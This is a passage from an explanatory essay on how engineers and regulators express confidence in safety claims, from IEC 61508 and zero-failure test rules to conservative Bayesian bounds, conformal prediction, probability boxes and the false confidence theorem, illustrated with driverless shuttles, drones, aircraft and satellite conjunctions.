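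Their experiment with 12 experts supports the skew. The experts gave their judgments after a 20-minute presentation about a nuclear safety function. They could then ask individually for more information, which the organisers later shared with everyone, and they ended by discussing their decisions with one another. They gave a new judgment at each stage. The mean of 0.01 came from the nine who were mostly confident, and left out the three doubters. If the doubters' mean were, for example, 0.1, averaging all 12 experts equally would give about 0.03, well into level 1. The official could not tell from a single confidence figure for the whole group whether every expert had a small doubt or a few had a large one. Knowing this would be useful because the official could ask the doubters for their reasons.

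### As confident as reasonably practicable

British safety regulation relies heavily on the principle that risks should be as low as reasonably practicable. Bloomfield and colleagues want a companion principle, that engineers should be as confident as reasonably practicable in their claims. They credit the idea to a study group on computers in the British nuclear industry. The group's report, *The use of computers in safety-critical applications* (Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield, 1998), recommended that official guidance formally recognise how much confidence people can place in a risk assessment, but nobody had adopted the companion principle by 2007.

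At first sight, the second principle seems to add little to the first, because checking software more thoroughly doesn't make it any safer unless somebody finds and fixes a fault. But checking can lower the mean of the assessor's beliefs, by ruling out the high failure probabilities in the tail. Take the unsure assessor with a mean of 0.01, and suppose the function then handles 300 realistic demands without failure. The mean falls to about 0.0035, and confidence in level 2 rises from 67% to about 98%, although nobody has changed the system. (The assessor should have given such a clean run only about one chance in five, so the test could easily have gone the other way.)

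Where engineers cannot do such tests, they can make a weaker claim. Bloomfield and colleagues describe assessors who are uncertain about a system and so treat it as level 1, although the evidence points to level 2. At the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England, doubts about how the developers produced the protection software led to a tenfold discount on its judged reliability. For arguments that rest only on having followed the right procedures, Bloomfield and colleagues suggest a discount of at least two levels.

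### What IEC 61508 requires

In 2007, Bloomfield and colleagues found that the first edition of IEC 61508 mentioned confidence only in scattered places. The standard required at least 70% confidence both in data on hardware failure rates and in a component's operating history. Elsewhere it gave 95% as an example of low effectiveness and 99.9% as one of high effectiveness. The part on software did not mention confidence, and no part set a confidence figure for the finished system.

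Bloomfield and colleagues compare the 70% for operating history with the 67% in their model, and remark that confidence this low would nearly push the mean into the next band. The comparison is loose, because the 70% appears to be a statistical confidence level, while the 67% is a degree of belief.

The current edition is the second, from 2010. Analog Devices' *How to Change the Confidence Level of Your Reliability Predictions* explains that some of its clauses require data at a 70% confidence level and others at 90%. These levels still apply to the data that go into the calculation. Voting on Part 2 of the third edition, the part that covers whole systems and their hardware, closed on 13 November 2026, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. The main changes to Part 2 listed by IEC (2026) include new requirements on common-cause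 failures, in which one cause disables several components, but none of them concerns confidence in the level achieved.

In the draft of Part 2 that IEC (2025) circulated for an earlier vote, the introduction states that the probability of systematic failures, which come from mistakes in design or specification, "cannot in general be quantified". Yet the draft allows developers to claim the target failure rate if they have met all the requirements. For design B, that would mean claiming a rate while leaving out the 10% doubt, since a misunderstanding by the engineers is the kind of mistake that causes systematic failures. Admittedly, nobody can measure this doubt as they measure the wear of a relay. But a developer who claims a numerical rate because it followed good procedures is relying on a belief that those procedures work, and an official could reasonably ask how strong that belief is.

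Guidance for autonomous systems calls for confidence but gives no figure. The University of York requires *sufficient confidence*, meaning enough to make a defensible decision on whether to allow the system to operate, and acknowledges that how much is enough is a subjective judgment.

### Whether the second number needs a third

If the engineers of B are 90% confident in their claim, one can ask how confident they are in the 90%, and Savage feared that such questions would never end. Kaplan and Garrick stop at two levels because the first is a frequency, which is a fact about the shuttle, and the second is somebody's knowledge of that fact. They doubt that a third number, expressing confidence in a state of confidence, would mean anything.

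Adding a third number, for uncertainty about the confidence itself, wouldn't change any predictions. Suppose the engineers can't decide whether the chance that they have misunderstood the shuttle is 5% or 15%, and consider both equally likely. Every prediction about the shuttle is then the same as if they had said 10%, the average, from the start. This includes the chance of 1,000 clean trips and what they should believe afterwards. The second number does affect predictions. If we replace B's two possible failure probabilities with their average, the prediction for the next trip stays the same, but the chance of 1,000 clean trips falls from 90% to 37%.

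The official may reasonably wonder whether these engineers are good at judging their own confidence, and can partly check by looking at how often their earlier claims at 90% confidence turned out to be true. If the record is poor, the official should hold a lower degree of belief than the engineers do, and can use that instead.

A more serious weakness is that Kaplan and Garrick's frequency, which they define by imagining the same course of action taken many times, has to be well defined. A shuttle whose software changes every month never makes a million trips in the same condition, so the engineers have to specify which software version and conditions the frequency describes. Otherwise, neither the frequency nor the confidence in it has a clear meaning.

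### Experts who cannot supply the curve

Both the family of curves and the lognormal model require a complete distribution of belief, and it is doubtful that experts have one. Bloomfield and colleagues concede that such distributions are hard to obtain, and add that some people would deny that experts have a complete distribution in their heads at all. An expert may be willing to say only "I am 90% sure that it fails on at most one trip in 1,000."

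Kaplan and Garrick rely less on introspection than this objection implies. To estimate how often a turbine shuts down unexpectedly at one power plant, they start from general engineering knowledge and update it with the records of similar plants, which gives a curve showing how much the rate varies from plant to plant. They use that curve as their starting belief about the plant in question, then update it with the plant's own record. The records of other driverless vehicles could be used in the same way for a shuttle, if those vehicles are similar enough.

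Data of this kind are scarcest where the doubt matters most. Lewis and colleagues defend expert judgment in general, noting that racetrack odds, which are only people's opinions, agree remarkably well with race results over time. But the people who set those odds have seen thousands of races. Lewis and colleagues expect very large errors only where there is no experience at all, as with the rupture of a reactor's pressure vessel, and they ask for extra caution with any result that depends on a judgment made without experience. B's 10% is such a judgment if nobody has built a similar shuttle before.

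The official can't work out the predictive probability if the expert gives only one limit and one degree of belief. "90% sure that it fails on at most one trip in 1,000" fits design B, whose predictive probability is about 0.001. It also fits a shuttle with a 10% chance of being a design that fails on one trip in 10, whose predictive probability is at least 0.01. To distinguish the two, the official needs to know how high the failure rate could be if the limit is wrong. The expert can give a second limit with a higher degree of belief, or give the mean alongside the first limit. For cases where the expert gives neither, Bloomfield and colleagues calculate the worst predictive probability compatible with the expert's one statement.

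## The case for statistical bounds from tests

An official who doesn't want to rely on anybody's degree of belief can ask for a test and a statistical bound. Frequentist statisticians prefer these bounds because the confidence comes from a procedure whose error rate they can calculate, not from an opinion about the shuttle. Two officials who disagree about how good the engineers are will still get the same bound from the same test.

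### The zero-failure rule

The 4,602 clean trips that support "fewer than one dangerous failure in 1,000 trips" at the 99% confidence level are one case of a general rule. If trips are independent, a shuttle whose failure probability is above some limit e completes N of them cleanly with a probability below (1 − e)^N. A town that wants to claim "failure probability at most e" at confidence level 1 − b therefore chooses N so that

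(1 − e)^N ≤ b,

and passes the shuttle only if all N trips are clean. Solving for N gives

N ≥ ln(b) / ln(1 − e) ≈ ln(1/b) / e.

| Claimed limit on the failure probability | Clean trips for 95% confidence | Clean trips for 99.9999% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 13,809 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 138,149 |
| 1 in a million | about 3.0 million | about 13.8 million |

A large increase in confidence takes relatively few extra trips. Going from 95% to 99.9999% makes a bad shuttle 50,000 times less likely to pass but takes only 4.6 times as many trips, whereas claiming a failure probability ten times lower takes ten times as many. More elaborate methods follow the same pattern. In the sample-size formula of *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions* (2026), confidence enters only through a logarithm, while the number of samples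 grows slightly faster than 1/e as the failure probability e falls.

The rule is hard on good shuttles. One that fails on only one trip in 10,000, ten times better than a limit of one in 1,000, still has about a 26% chance of failing at least once in 2,995 trips. A town can be more lenient by allowing k failures in N trips. The upper bound is then the largest e for which

Σ (from j = 0 to k) C(N, j) e^j (1 − e)^(N − j) ≥ b,

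where C(N, j) is the number of ways to choose j trips out of N. With k = 0 this is the zero-failure rule. With one failure allowed, a claim of one in 1,000 at 95% confidence takes about 4,740 trips instead of 2,995.

The town has to choose its rule before the test. Suppose it plans to require no failures in 2,995 trips, sees one failure, and extends the test to 4,740 trips, now allowing one failure in total. Either rule alone would pass a shuttle that fails on one trip in 1,000 about 5% of the time, but a town that accepts a pass under either rule will accept such a shuttle about 7.6% of the time.

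The engineers of design B needed only 239 clean trips to become 99% confident that it fails on at most one trip in a million. Under the zero-failure rule, they would have needed about 4.6 million. The difference comes entirely from their prior belief that B either fails once in a million trips or fails so often that a short test would probably reveal it. A frequentist would object that the 239 trips are very little evidence about B unless that belief is right, and a Bayesian would answer that applying the zero-failure rule leaves out all of the engineers' prior knowledge.

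Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, prefer the Bayesian approach, partly because it gives a probability for the event of interest and not just a bound on a parameter. But they find that the two approaches generally agree to within a factor of ten unless the Bayesian starts with extremely strong beliefs, which they think need a scientific foundation.

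### What the rule takes for granted

Safety assessors report that many developers want to put their operating hours into a formula like this and read off a safety level. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, warn that this generally won't work, because the formula applies only if the trials are independent and have the same failure probability, the testers notice every failure, and future inputs follow exactly the same distribution as those in the record.

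A new user's inputs must match those in the operating record exactly. Some critical software has a maintenance mode, switched on by a particular combination of inputs, in which it no longer performs its safety function. Operating records usually leave this mode out. A new user whose inputs differ from the record only in including that combination can therefore get failures that nothing in the record suggested.

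In another case, a developer assured assessors that its software did not depend on GPS, and had tried to rule this out. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working as intended. Testing with a good GPS signal would not have revealed the dependence, however many hours the software ran without failure.

The assumption that trips are independent can fail just as easily. If a shuttle makes its 2,995 test trips over 30 days, and the day's weather largely determines whether it is dangerous, the town has closer to 30 independent trials than 2,995. If the weather alone determines it, 30 days without a failure support only the claim that at most about one day in ten is dangerous, at 95% confidence.

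*Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (2025) splits the error in a safety estimate into three parts: error in the assumed distribution of scenarios, error in the model of the system, and error from a limited number of samples. A statistical bound covers only the last part. If an official thinks there is a 2% chance that the test trips don't represent real use, the extra 10,814 trips needed for 99.9999% confidence don't reduce that 2%, and it would be better to spend the money on checking how well the trips match real use.

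### Interval models

Testing whole trips makes no use of what engineers know about how accidents happen. They can often support a stronger claim by splitting the trip into stages. Suppose a shuttle can hit a pedestrian only if somebody steps into the road and the shuttle then fails to stop. In 1,000 trips, somebody steps out on ten. In 1,000 staged emergency stops, the shuttle stops every time. At 97.5% confidence each, the upper bounds are 0.0183 for somebody stepping out and 0.00368 for failing to stop. The chance that the procedure gets at least one of the two bounds wrong is at most 2.5% + 2.5% = 5%. So at 95% confidence, the chance of hitting a pedestrian on a trip is at most

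0.0183 × 0.00368 ≈ 0.000067,

or about one in 15,000. Testing whole trips would have taken about 44,000 clean ones to support the same claim. The saving depends on the world model, however. If the shuttle can also hit somebody who is standing at a bus stop, or if people tend to step out in the dark and all the staged stops took place in daylight, the bound is wrong.

Verification researchers automate this reasoning for models with a very large number of stages. They usually model the world as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states (for example, a drone's position and speed in coarse steps), the actions available in each state, and the probability that each action leads to each next state. Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, count "probably approximately correct" (PAC)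 results among the strongest guarantees possible when these probabilities are unknown. A PAC result has one number for how far off the answer may be and another for the confidence that the error is within that limit.

Badings, Romao and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Control for Dynamical Systems With Non-Gaussian Noise via Formal Abstractions*, use a drone in gusty wind as their running example. The distribution of the gusts is unknown, but engineers can collect samples from a simulator, old records or experiments. The method divides the drone's possible positions and speeds into regions. For each action, it counts how many sampled gusts would carry the drone into each region, and turns each count into an interval that contains the true transition probability with confidence 1 − b.

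The solver then uses the worst probabilities the intervals allow. Suppose an action keeps the drone on course with a probability between 0.90 and 0.97, pushes it close to a wall with a probability between 0.02 and 0.06, and crashes it into the wall with a probability between 0.001 and 0.01. The three must add up to 1, so the worst case is 0.01 for the crash and 0.06 for the near miss, leaving 0.93 for staying on course. The solver repeats this for every state and action, and looks for the controller with the highest worst-case probability of reaching the goal without a crash. If all the intervals are right, the real drone's probability of doing so is at least that high.

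All the intervals have to be right at once. Badings and colleagues add up the intervals' chances of error, as in the pedestrian example, so the overall chance of an error is at most b times the number of different intervals. A model with 100 million different intervals needs b = 10⁻¹⁰ for each to reach 99% confidence overall. For a transition that never occurs in the samples, this takes only about five times as many samples as a single interval at 99%.

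A model built on plain averages can be badly wrong. In the pedestrian example, the shuttle stopped every time, so the model would put the chance of failing to stop at zero, which implies that the shuttle never hits anybody. Badings and colleagues report that intervals gave significantly more robust results than such point estimates in their experiments. *Correct-by-Construction Control for Stochastic and Uncertain Dynamical Models via Formal Abstractions* (2023) describes the same approach for a simulated drone in turbulence. When the turbulence is light, the computed controller steers the drone along a short but narrow path to the goal.

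Many of these methods repeat the mistake of the town that extended its test. If the final bounds are too wide, they collect more samples and calculate new intervals at the same confidence level, until the result is precise enough. Kueffner and colleagues compare this to repeating an experiment until the result "looks right", and find that it invalidates the correctness proofs of most earlier work. The drone method also keeps b fixed from round to round, so strictly speaking, its stated confidence holds only if the number of samples is chosen in advance. A confidence sequence solves this problem. It is a series of intervals that, with the stated confidence, are all correct at once, however long the sampling continues. This need not require more samples, since the tool that Kueffner and colleagues built needed on average 50 times fewer than the previous best.

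Transitions that never appear in the samples cause a deeper problem if the claim has no time limit. Kueffner and colleagues ask for the chance that a coin will eventually land heads if someone keeps tossing it. The answer is 1 if heads is possible and 0 if it isn't, and no finite run of tails can show which. Nor can a finite test show that a fleet will never have a particular kind of accident. *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* (2026) proves a similar result, and shows that a guarantee becomes possible if the engineers know a lower bound on the probability of every possible transition, which has to come from outside the test. Badings and colleagues make the stronger assumption that a region no sample reaches has probability zero, which is risky if that region contains a hazard such as a wall.

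### The scenario approach and conformal prediction

Engineers often want to use data to design a system as well as to test it. Suppose they choose the smallest following distance that would have prevented a collision in every one of N recorded emergency stops. They have fitted the distance to the data, so they can't simply count the N stops as clean trials. The scenario approach corrects for this. If the design has d adjustable numbers and the engineers drop the k most demanding scenarios, the chance that a new scenario violates the design is at most e, with confidence 1 − b, provided that

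C(k + d − 1, k) × Σ (from i = 0 to k + d − 1) C(N, i) e^i (1 − e)^(N − i) ≤ b.

If the design has one adjustable number and the engineers drop no scenarios, the condition is again (1 − e)^N ≤ b, so 2,995 recorded stops are enough to support a bound of one in 1,000 at 95% confidence. With five adjustable numbers, they need about 9,150. The scenarios must be independent and come from the same distribution as future ones. This version also requires the problem to be convex, which roughly means that any blend of two acceptable designs is also acceptable.

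Conformal prediction leaves the design alone and puts a margin around its predictions. Suppose a neural network predicts where a pedestrian will be in two seconds. The engineers measure its error on K new pedestrians, sort the errors by size, and take the one in position

⌈(K + 1)(1 − e)⌉,

rounding up, as the radius of a circle around each future prediction. The next pedestrian then falls outside the circle with a probability of at most e. The network can be as bad as it likes, since a bad one merely gets a larger circle. The condition is that the K pedestrians and the next one are independent draws from the same distribution.

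That probability is an average over all the sets of K pedestrians the engineers could have measured. With K = 999 and e = 0.001, the radius is the largest error in the set. Over many repetitions, the average miss rate is at most one in 1,000, but in any one repetition the chance that the true miss rate is higher can be as high as 0.999^999 ≈ 37%. Ordinary conformal prediction therefore gives a single number, much like a predictive probability, without a confidence level for it. Engineers who also want 95% confidence that the miss rate is at most one in 1,000 can apply the zero-failure rule, measuring 2,995 pedestrians instead of 999 and still using the largest error.

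*Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization* (O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos, 2025) explains the similarity by deriving well-known bounds of the scenario approach from conformal prediction, and the basic conformal guarantee from a scenario problem with one adjustable number.

Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak (2026), in *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis*, compare the methods on a Duffing oscillator, a standard example of chaotic motion. They used 1,500 samples to draw a region that should contain the oscillator's future state, then tested it on fresh samples at a confidence level of 99.9999999%. Counting misses and applying the binomial bound gave a maximum miss rate of 2.26% with 1,500 test samples and 0.73% with 15,000. Conformal prediction gave 2.80% and 0.84%. Its bounds were looser because its error rate has to be fixed beforehand,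 so a bound that uses the observed number of misses must divide b, the allowed probability that the bound is wrong, among all the numbers of misses that could have occurred. Dietrich and colleagues generally recommend the simple count or the scenario approach. In this example, the allowed probability that the bound is wrong is one in a billion, while the miss rate it permits is around 1%.

### Failures too rare to test for

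Requirements for aircraft are far stricter. The best-known one allows fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per hour of flight. Littlewood and Strigini point out that this is not absurdly cautious, since a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. Under the zero-failure rule, showing at 95% confidence that an aircraft meets this requirement takes about three billion failure-free hours, or roughly 340,000 years with one aircraft flying continuously.

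A Bayesian who starts out knowing nothing does not escape. In Littlewood and Strigini's model, after t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of surviving another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

A system that has run for a given time without failure has an even chance of running for that long again without failure. An even chance of a billion hours without failure therefore requires first observing a billion hours without failure.

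Testing many copies of a system at once can still take too long to be practical. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a system with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ on a ten-hour mission. Observing one failure would take over a million years with one copy and 114 years with 10,000.

Developers also fix faults as they find them, but with diminishing returns, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first. Littlewood and Strigini analysed test data from a command and control system. After the 40th failure, the total test time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure. After the 130th, it was 70 times. A developer's good record also provides only limited assurance. If its last five products all met their targets, someone with no other information should give the sixth a (5 + 1)/(5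 + 2) chance of doing so, or about 86%.

They suggest designing the surroundings so that nobody needs such reliable software. Under British nuclear guidelines at the time, nobody could assume that safety-critical software fails on fewer than one demand in 10,000, and separate safety mechanisms had to provide any further reliability needed. Showing a failure rate of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 demands without a failure, which is a realistic test for some systems.

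Computers have since become much faster, allowing developers to run far longer tests in simulation. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that this has moved the limits, but say that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the simulator and the program that checks the answers can be trusted. They also complain that people cite them for a fixed limit of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵, which they never proposed. How much a test can show depends on the system and on how much testing is feasible. They say that if they rewrote the paper, they would mainly put more emphasis on confidence and epistemic uncertainty.

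### Predicting human drivers

A driverless vehicle's world model has to include other people, and rare human behaviour is hard to learn from data. Many planners predict a region that another car will stay inside with high probability, then keep their own car out of it. In *Limits of Probabilistic Safety Guarantees when Considering Human Uncertainty*, Cheng, Murray and Burdick (2021) found that published methods of this kind allowed an error probability of 0.001 or more. Over successive ten-second plans, an error probability of 0.001 would mean a safety violation about every three hours. They estimate that human drivers achieve an error probability below 10⁻⁷, and argue that driverless cars need 10⁻⁸.

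They tested the common types of model on drone recordings of German motorway traffic. The test favoured the models, since it used only situations similar to some in the training data and supplied each car's target lane in advance. Even so, models that assume a normal (Gaussian) distribution were reasonable only down to error probabilities of about 0.01. Below that, cars left the predicted region far more often than the models implied, and mixing several normal distributions did not help. Methods that make no assumption about the distribution were limited by the amount of data. With 40,000 similar trajectories, the scenario approach reached only about 10⁻⁴, roughly what the zero-failure rule predicts.

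Cheng and colleagues then measured how accuracy improved with more data and extended the trend. Reaching 10⁻⁸ would take trillions of kilometres of driving. For comparison, all the cars and trucks in the United States drove about 5 trillion kilometres in 2018. The extrapolation is long, but a theoretical lower bound on the data needed also grows as 1/e, so a better learning method is unlikely to avoid the problem.

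Another car can leave its predicted region without causing a crash, because it may swerve where nobody is or the driverless car may brake in time. The real crash rate could be much lower than the error probability of the predictions, but a guarantee based on the predictions can't establish that lower rate. Markkula and Dogar (2022), in *Models of human behavior for human-robot interaction and automated driving*, argue that a model of people needs to be accurate only in the respects that most affect the outcome. For following another car, the model may only need to include the uncommon extremes of speed and braking, without explaining why drivers react late. This makes the modelling easier, but a certifier who wants 10⁻⁸ still has to know how often the extremes occur.

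Cheng and colleagues propose to rely less on probabilities and more on contracts, which are rules that road users are assumed to obey. For example, a driver may not pretend to let a merging car in and then speed up to hit it. If they assume that everyone obeys the contract, the engineers could prove that the vehicle is safe without estimating how rare such behaviour is. But some drivers break rules, and the chance that one does becomes assumption doubt about the proof. To show from driving records alone that this chance is below 10⁻⁸, the engineers would need as much data as before.

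## The case for worst-case bounds when the model may be wrong

A single statement such as "I am 90% sure that the shuttle fails dangerously on at most one trip in 1,000" limits the predictive probability but does not determine it. Bloomfield and colleagues calculate the highest value compatible with such a statement, in an early example of what their group now calls conservative Bayesian inference.

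Let y be the claimed limit and x the assessor's doubt, the degree of belief that the true failure probability is higher than y. The remaining belief, 1 − x, belongs somewhere between 0 and y, and the worst place for it is y itself. The doubt belongs somewhere between y and 1, and the worst place for it is 1, a shuttle that fails on every trip. The predictive probability is then

(1 − x)y + x = x + y − xy.

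For the 90% statement, this is 0.1 + 0.001 − 0.0001 = 0.1009, or about one trip in ten. Design B fits the same statement, but its predictive probability is about 100 times lower. The bound is higher because it assumes that the shuttle always fails if the claim is wrong. The assessor's statement allows this, although nobody believes it.

Since x and y play the same part in the formula, the bound can never be lower than the doubt. This is awkward for a common way of arguing in safety cases. During the licensing of Sizewell B, Bishop and colleagues recall, some of the reasoning seemed to be that the assessors were fairly confident of a failure probability below one in 10,000, so they could claim only one in 1,000 and treat that figure as true. To justify this from beliefs alone, they would have needed

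x + 0.0001 − 0.0001x = 0.001,

which gives x ≈ 0.0009, or 99.91% confidence in the stronger claim. Nobody recorded how confident the assessors actually were. A claim of one in 100,000 would take more than 99.999% confidence, and Bloomfield and colleagues doubt that real experts would ever state such a figure, or that others would believe them if they did.

The requirement is much easier to meet if the assessor can also limit how wrong the claim might be. If the claimed failure probability is one in 10,000 and the assessor is certain that the true value is at most 100 times higher, the worst case is one in 100. Then 91% confidence in the claim is enough to support a failure probability of one in 1,000. Bloomfield and colleagues mention this possibility but warn that such a limit is harder to defend.

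### Doubt about a one-in-a-billion claim

Nobody can test an aircraft for long enough to show a failure probability of 10⁻⁹. Regulators accept such claims because the manufacturer followed thorough design and checking practices, and every now and then a claim turns out to be wrong. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, cite the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as examples of how badly wrong. They consider an assessor who is 99% sure that a new system fails on at most one occasion in a billion, and certain that it fails on at most one in 1,000 even if the claim is wrong. The bound for the next occasion is

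0.99 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.01 × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁵.

That is 10,000 times the claimed figure, and almost all of it comes from the 1% doubt. If the engineers strengthened the claim to one in a trillion with the same confidence, the bound would hardly change, but halving their doubt would halve it.

The blog post *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* makes a similar point about an election model that gives one candidate a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning. Political scientists build completely confused models, and programmers introduce ruinous bugs, more often than once in a billion times. When a model puts a risk at one in a billion, such mistakes can't cancel out, because the true risk may be a million times higher but can be lower by at most one in a billion.

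If the assessor were not certain about "at most one in 1,000", the worst alternative would be failure every time, and the bound would be 0.01 instead of 0.00001. A worst-case calculation therefore still depends on a judgment about how bad things can get. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini suspect that carefully demonstrated claims are usually not very dangerously wrong, and suggest that companies and regulators study how often past claims were wrong and by how much. Such a study would give the assessor some evidence for both the doubt and the worst alternative.

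### What clean trips add

One clean trip is enough to rule out a shuttle that fails every time. After n clean trips, Bayes' theorem multiplies the weight of each possible failure probability p by (1 − p)ⁿ, the chance that such a shuttle would have got through them all. Bishop and colleagues proved in 2011 that the worst beliefs compatible with the assessor's original statement still consist of two points, y and some higher value z. The bound is the largest value, over all z, of

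[(1 − x) y (1 − y)ⁿ + x z (1 − z)ⁿ] / [(1 − x)(1 − y)ⁿ + x (1 − z)ⁿ].

The worst z is close to 1/n. A shuttle that fails much more often than that would probably have failed already, and one that fails much less often adds little to the risk. The term z(1 − z)ⁿ, which combines these two effects, is largest at z = 1/(n + 1), where it is about 0.37/n. For a fairly small doubt and more than a few trips, this gives a convenient approximation:

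bound ≈ y + 0.37x / ((1 − x)n).

Suppose the assessor is 80% confident in a failure probability of at most one in 100,000. Before the first trip, the bound is 0.2. After 1,000 clean trips, it is about

0.00001 + 0.37 × 0.25 / 1,000 ≈ 0.0001,

or one in 10,000. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, who give this example, admit that the progress may feel slow, since the bound is still ten times the original claim.

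Testing lowers the bound much faster at the start. Without any tests, the assessors of a system like Sizewell B's need 99.91% confidence that its failure probability is at most one in 10,000 to support a figure of one in 1,000. With 90% confidence in the same claim, they would need 44 clean demands. The zero-failure rule takes 2,995 clean demands to support one in 1,000 at 95% confidence, but it limits the failure probability itself, whereas the conservative bound applies to the predictive probability and uses the assessors' 90% confidence.

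Bishop and colleagues tabulated the bound for a claim of at most one failure in 2,000 demands (0.0005). In the last column below, the assessor is again 99% sure of the claim, but that 99% includes a 50% probability that the system has no faults.

| Clean demands | 90% sure | 99% sure | 99% sure, with 50% belief in no faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.0105 | 0.0102 |
| 10 | 0.0042 | 0.00085 | 0.00060 |
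| 100 | 0.00089 | 0.00054 | 0.00028 |
| 1,000 | 0.00054 | 0.00050 | 0.00019 |

Unless the assessor has some belief that the system has no faults, the bound can never fall below the original claim, however long the system runs without failure, because the calculation places all of the assessor's confidence exactly at the limit. Bishop and colleagues think most experts would find this too cautious. Even a small belief that the system is perfect allows the bound to fall below the original claim. An expert might hold such a belief about a very simple, formally verified program, but it would be hard to defend for a shuttle whose neural network is bound to misread some images.

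The method also gives a cautious check on design B, whose engineers are 90% sure that it fails on at most one trip in a million. After 1,000 clean trips, they put its predictive probability of failure at 0.00000105, while the conservative bound is about 0.00004, or one in 25,000. The bound is higher because it allows for a bad B that fails on one trip in 1,000, which could easily have completed 1,000 trips without failing. The engineers assume that a bad B fails on one trip in 100, which the clean trips practically rule out. An official who trusts the engineers' 90% but not their assumed failure rate for a bad B could use the higher figure.

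The clean trips must still resemble future ones. Trips in real service generally do, but gathering evidence this way puts passengers at risk. In the example with 80% confidence, the chance of at least one dangerous failure during the first 1,000 trips could be as high as 21%. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini therefore recommend introducing new systems in small numbers and watching for near misses as well as accidents.

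### Probability boxes

In the best case, 90% of the assessor's belief sits at zero and the other 10% just above one in 1,000, which gives a predictive probability of 0.0001. "90% sure of at most one in 1,000" is therefore compatible with any predictive probability from 0.0001 to 0.1009, and conservative Bayesian inference gives the upper end.

Engineers can draw limits of this kind around a whole distribution, forming what is called a probability box. Suppose the shuttle's emergency stopping distance varies between stops, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 metre. The mean depends on the tyres and the load, and the engineers know only that it lies between 8 and 9 metres. For each possible mean, they plot the chance of stopping within each distance, and the two outermost curves form the edges of the box. The slope of the curves shows the aleatoric uncertainty, and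 the gap between the outermost two shows the epistemic uncertainty.

The shuttle needs more than 11 metres on 0.13% of stops if the mean is 8 metres, and on 2.3% if the mean is 9 metres. A Bayesian who considered every mean in between equally likely would report 0.8%. That is just over a third of the true rate for a shuttle with worn tyres, and the engineers have no evidence that the means are equally likely. But the box does not show whether the 2.3% is a realistic possibility or an extreme one, which a town would want to know before paying for better brakes.

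Boxes can also become very wide when engineers combine them. In the Reactor Safety Study, each of three control rods failed about once in 10,000 times. Without assumptions about whether the rods fail together, engineers can say only that the chance of all three failing is between zero and one in 10,000. This range includes both of the figures that the study's analysts combined, but its upper end is 100 times the larger figure. To narrow the range, engineers would have to find out how often one rod's failure affects its neighbours.

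### When worse data make a collision look less likely

When another object is about to pass close to a satellite, the operator estimates the probability of a collision from noisy measurements of both orbits and decides whether to move the satellite. *Satellite conjunction analysis and the false confidence theorem* (Balch, Martin and Ferson, 2017) examines a paradox in these calculations called probability dilution, in which worse data appear to reduce the risk. This paradox has given some statisticians another reason to distrust single probabilities.

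In a simplified version, the objects collide if their centres pass within a distance R of each other, and the estimate of their relative position has a normal error with standard deviation σ in each of two directions. The operator starts from a flat prior, which treats every relative position as equally likely. If the measurements then point to a direct hit, the probability of a collision is

1 − exp(−R² / 2σ²).

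When the measurement indicates a direct hit, the calculated chance of collision is 86% if the error is half of R, 39% if it equals R, and only 0.5% if it is ten times R. No other measurement gives a higher chance of collision, so with an error ten times R the calculation always gives at least a 99.5% chance of a safe pass, even when the satellites are going to collide.

Cunen, Hjort and Schweder (2020), in *Confidence in confidence distributions!*, simulated satellites passing at a distance of 1.99, where anything below 2.00 is a collision. The average Bayesian probability of a miss rose as they added noise. They prefer a confidence distribution, which combines the bounds for every confidence level into one curve. With this method, the operator would be more than 95% confident of a miss in only about 5% of the simulated cases. In another example, with a measured distance of 5 and an error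 of 2.5, the Bayesian calculation gives a collision probability of just under 5%, while the confidence distribution gives 22% confidence in a collision.

The false confidence theorem generalises the paradox. Suppose a method turns data into ordinary probabilities. Then there is always some false statement, and some small number a, such that

P(the method gives the false statement a probability of at least 1 − a) > a.

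If we draw a tiny circle around an object's true position, the claim that the object is outside the circle is false, but anyone with imperfect data will consider it almost certain. Many instances of the theorem are harmless because nobody would normally ask about such a circle. Carmichael and Williams (2018), in *An exposition of the false confidence theorem*, find that the more extreme instances tend to involve a nonlinear function of several unknown quantities. The distance between two satellites is such a function, and their operator does care about the small circle, because it is the region in which they collide.

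Martin (2024) explains in *Which statistical hypotheses are afflicted with false confidence?* that a method can protect every statement from false confidence only if the degrees of belief it assigns are imprecise. The degrees of belief in "collision" and "no collision" then need not add up to 1, so an operator with poor data can have little belief in either.

Driverless vehicles could have the same problem. Suppose a shuttle brakes whenever the calculated chance of hitting a pedestrian exceeds 1%. In thick fog, the error in its estimate of the pedestrian's position grows to ten times the collision distance. If the shuttle calculates as the satellite operator does, the calculated chance never exceeds 0.5%, so the shuttle never brakes.

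Bayesians reply that the low probability is correct. Commenters on the LessWrong post *the false confidence theorem and bayesian reasoning* point out that satellites are tiny compared with the space around them, so two satellites about which we know nothing will very probably miss each other. Someone who knows nothing about tomorrow's lottery numbers can likewise be confident of not winning. Throwing away good data never helps, because it makes real collisions harder to spot. One commenter argues that if the tracking can't be improved, operators should manoeuvre to avoid any approach within the tracking error and accept that most of these manoeuvres will be unnecessary.

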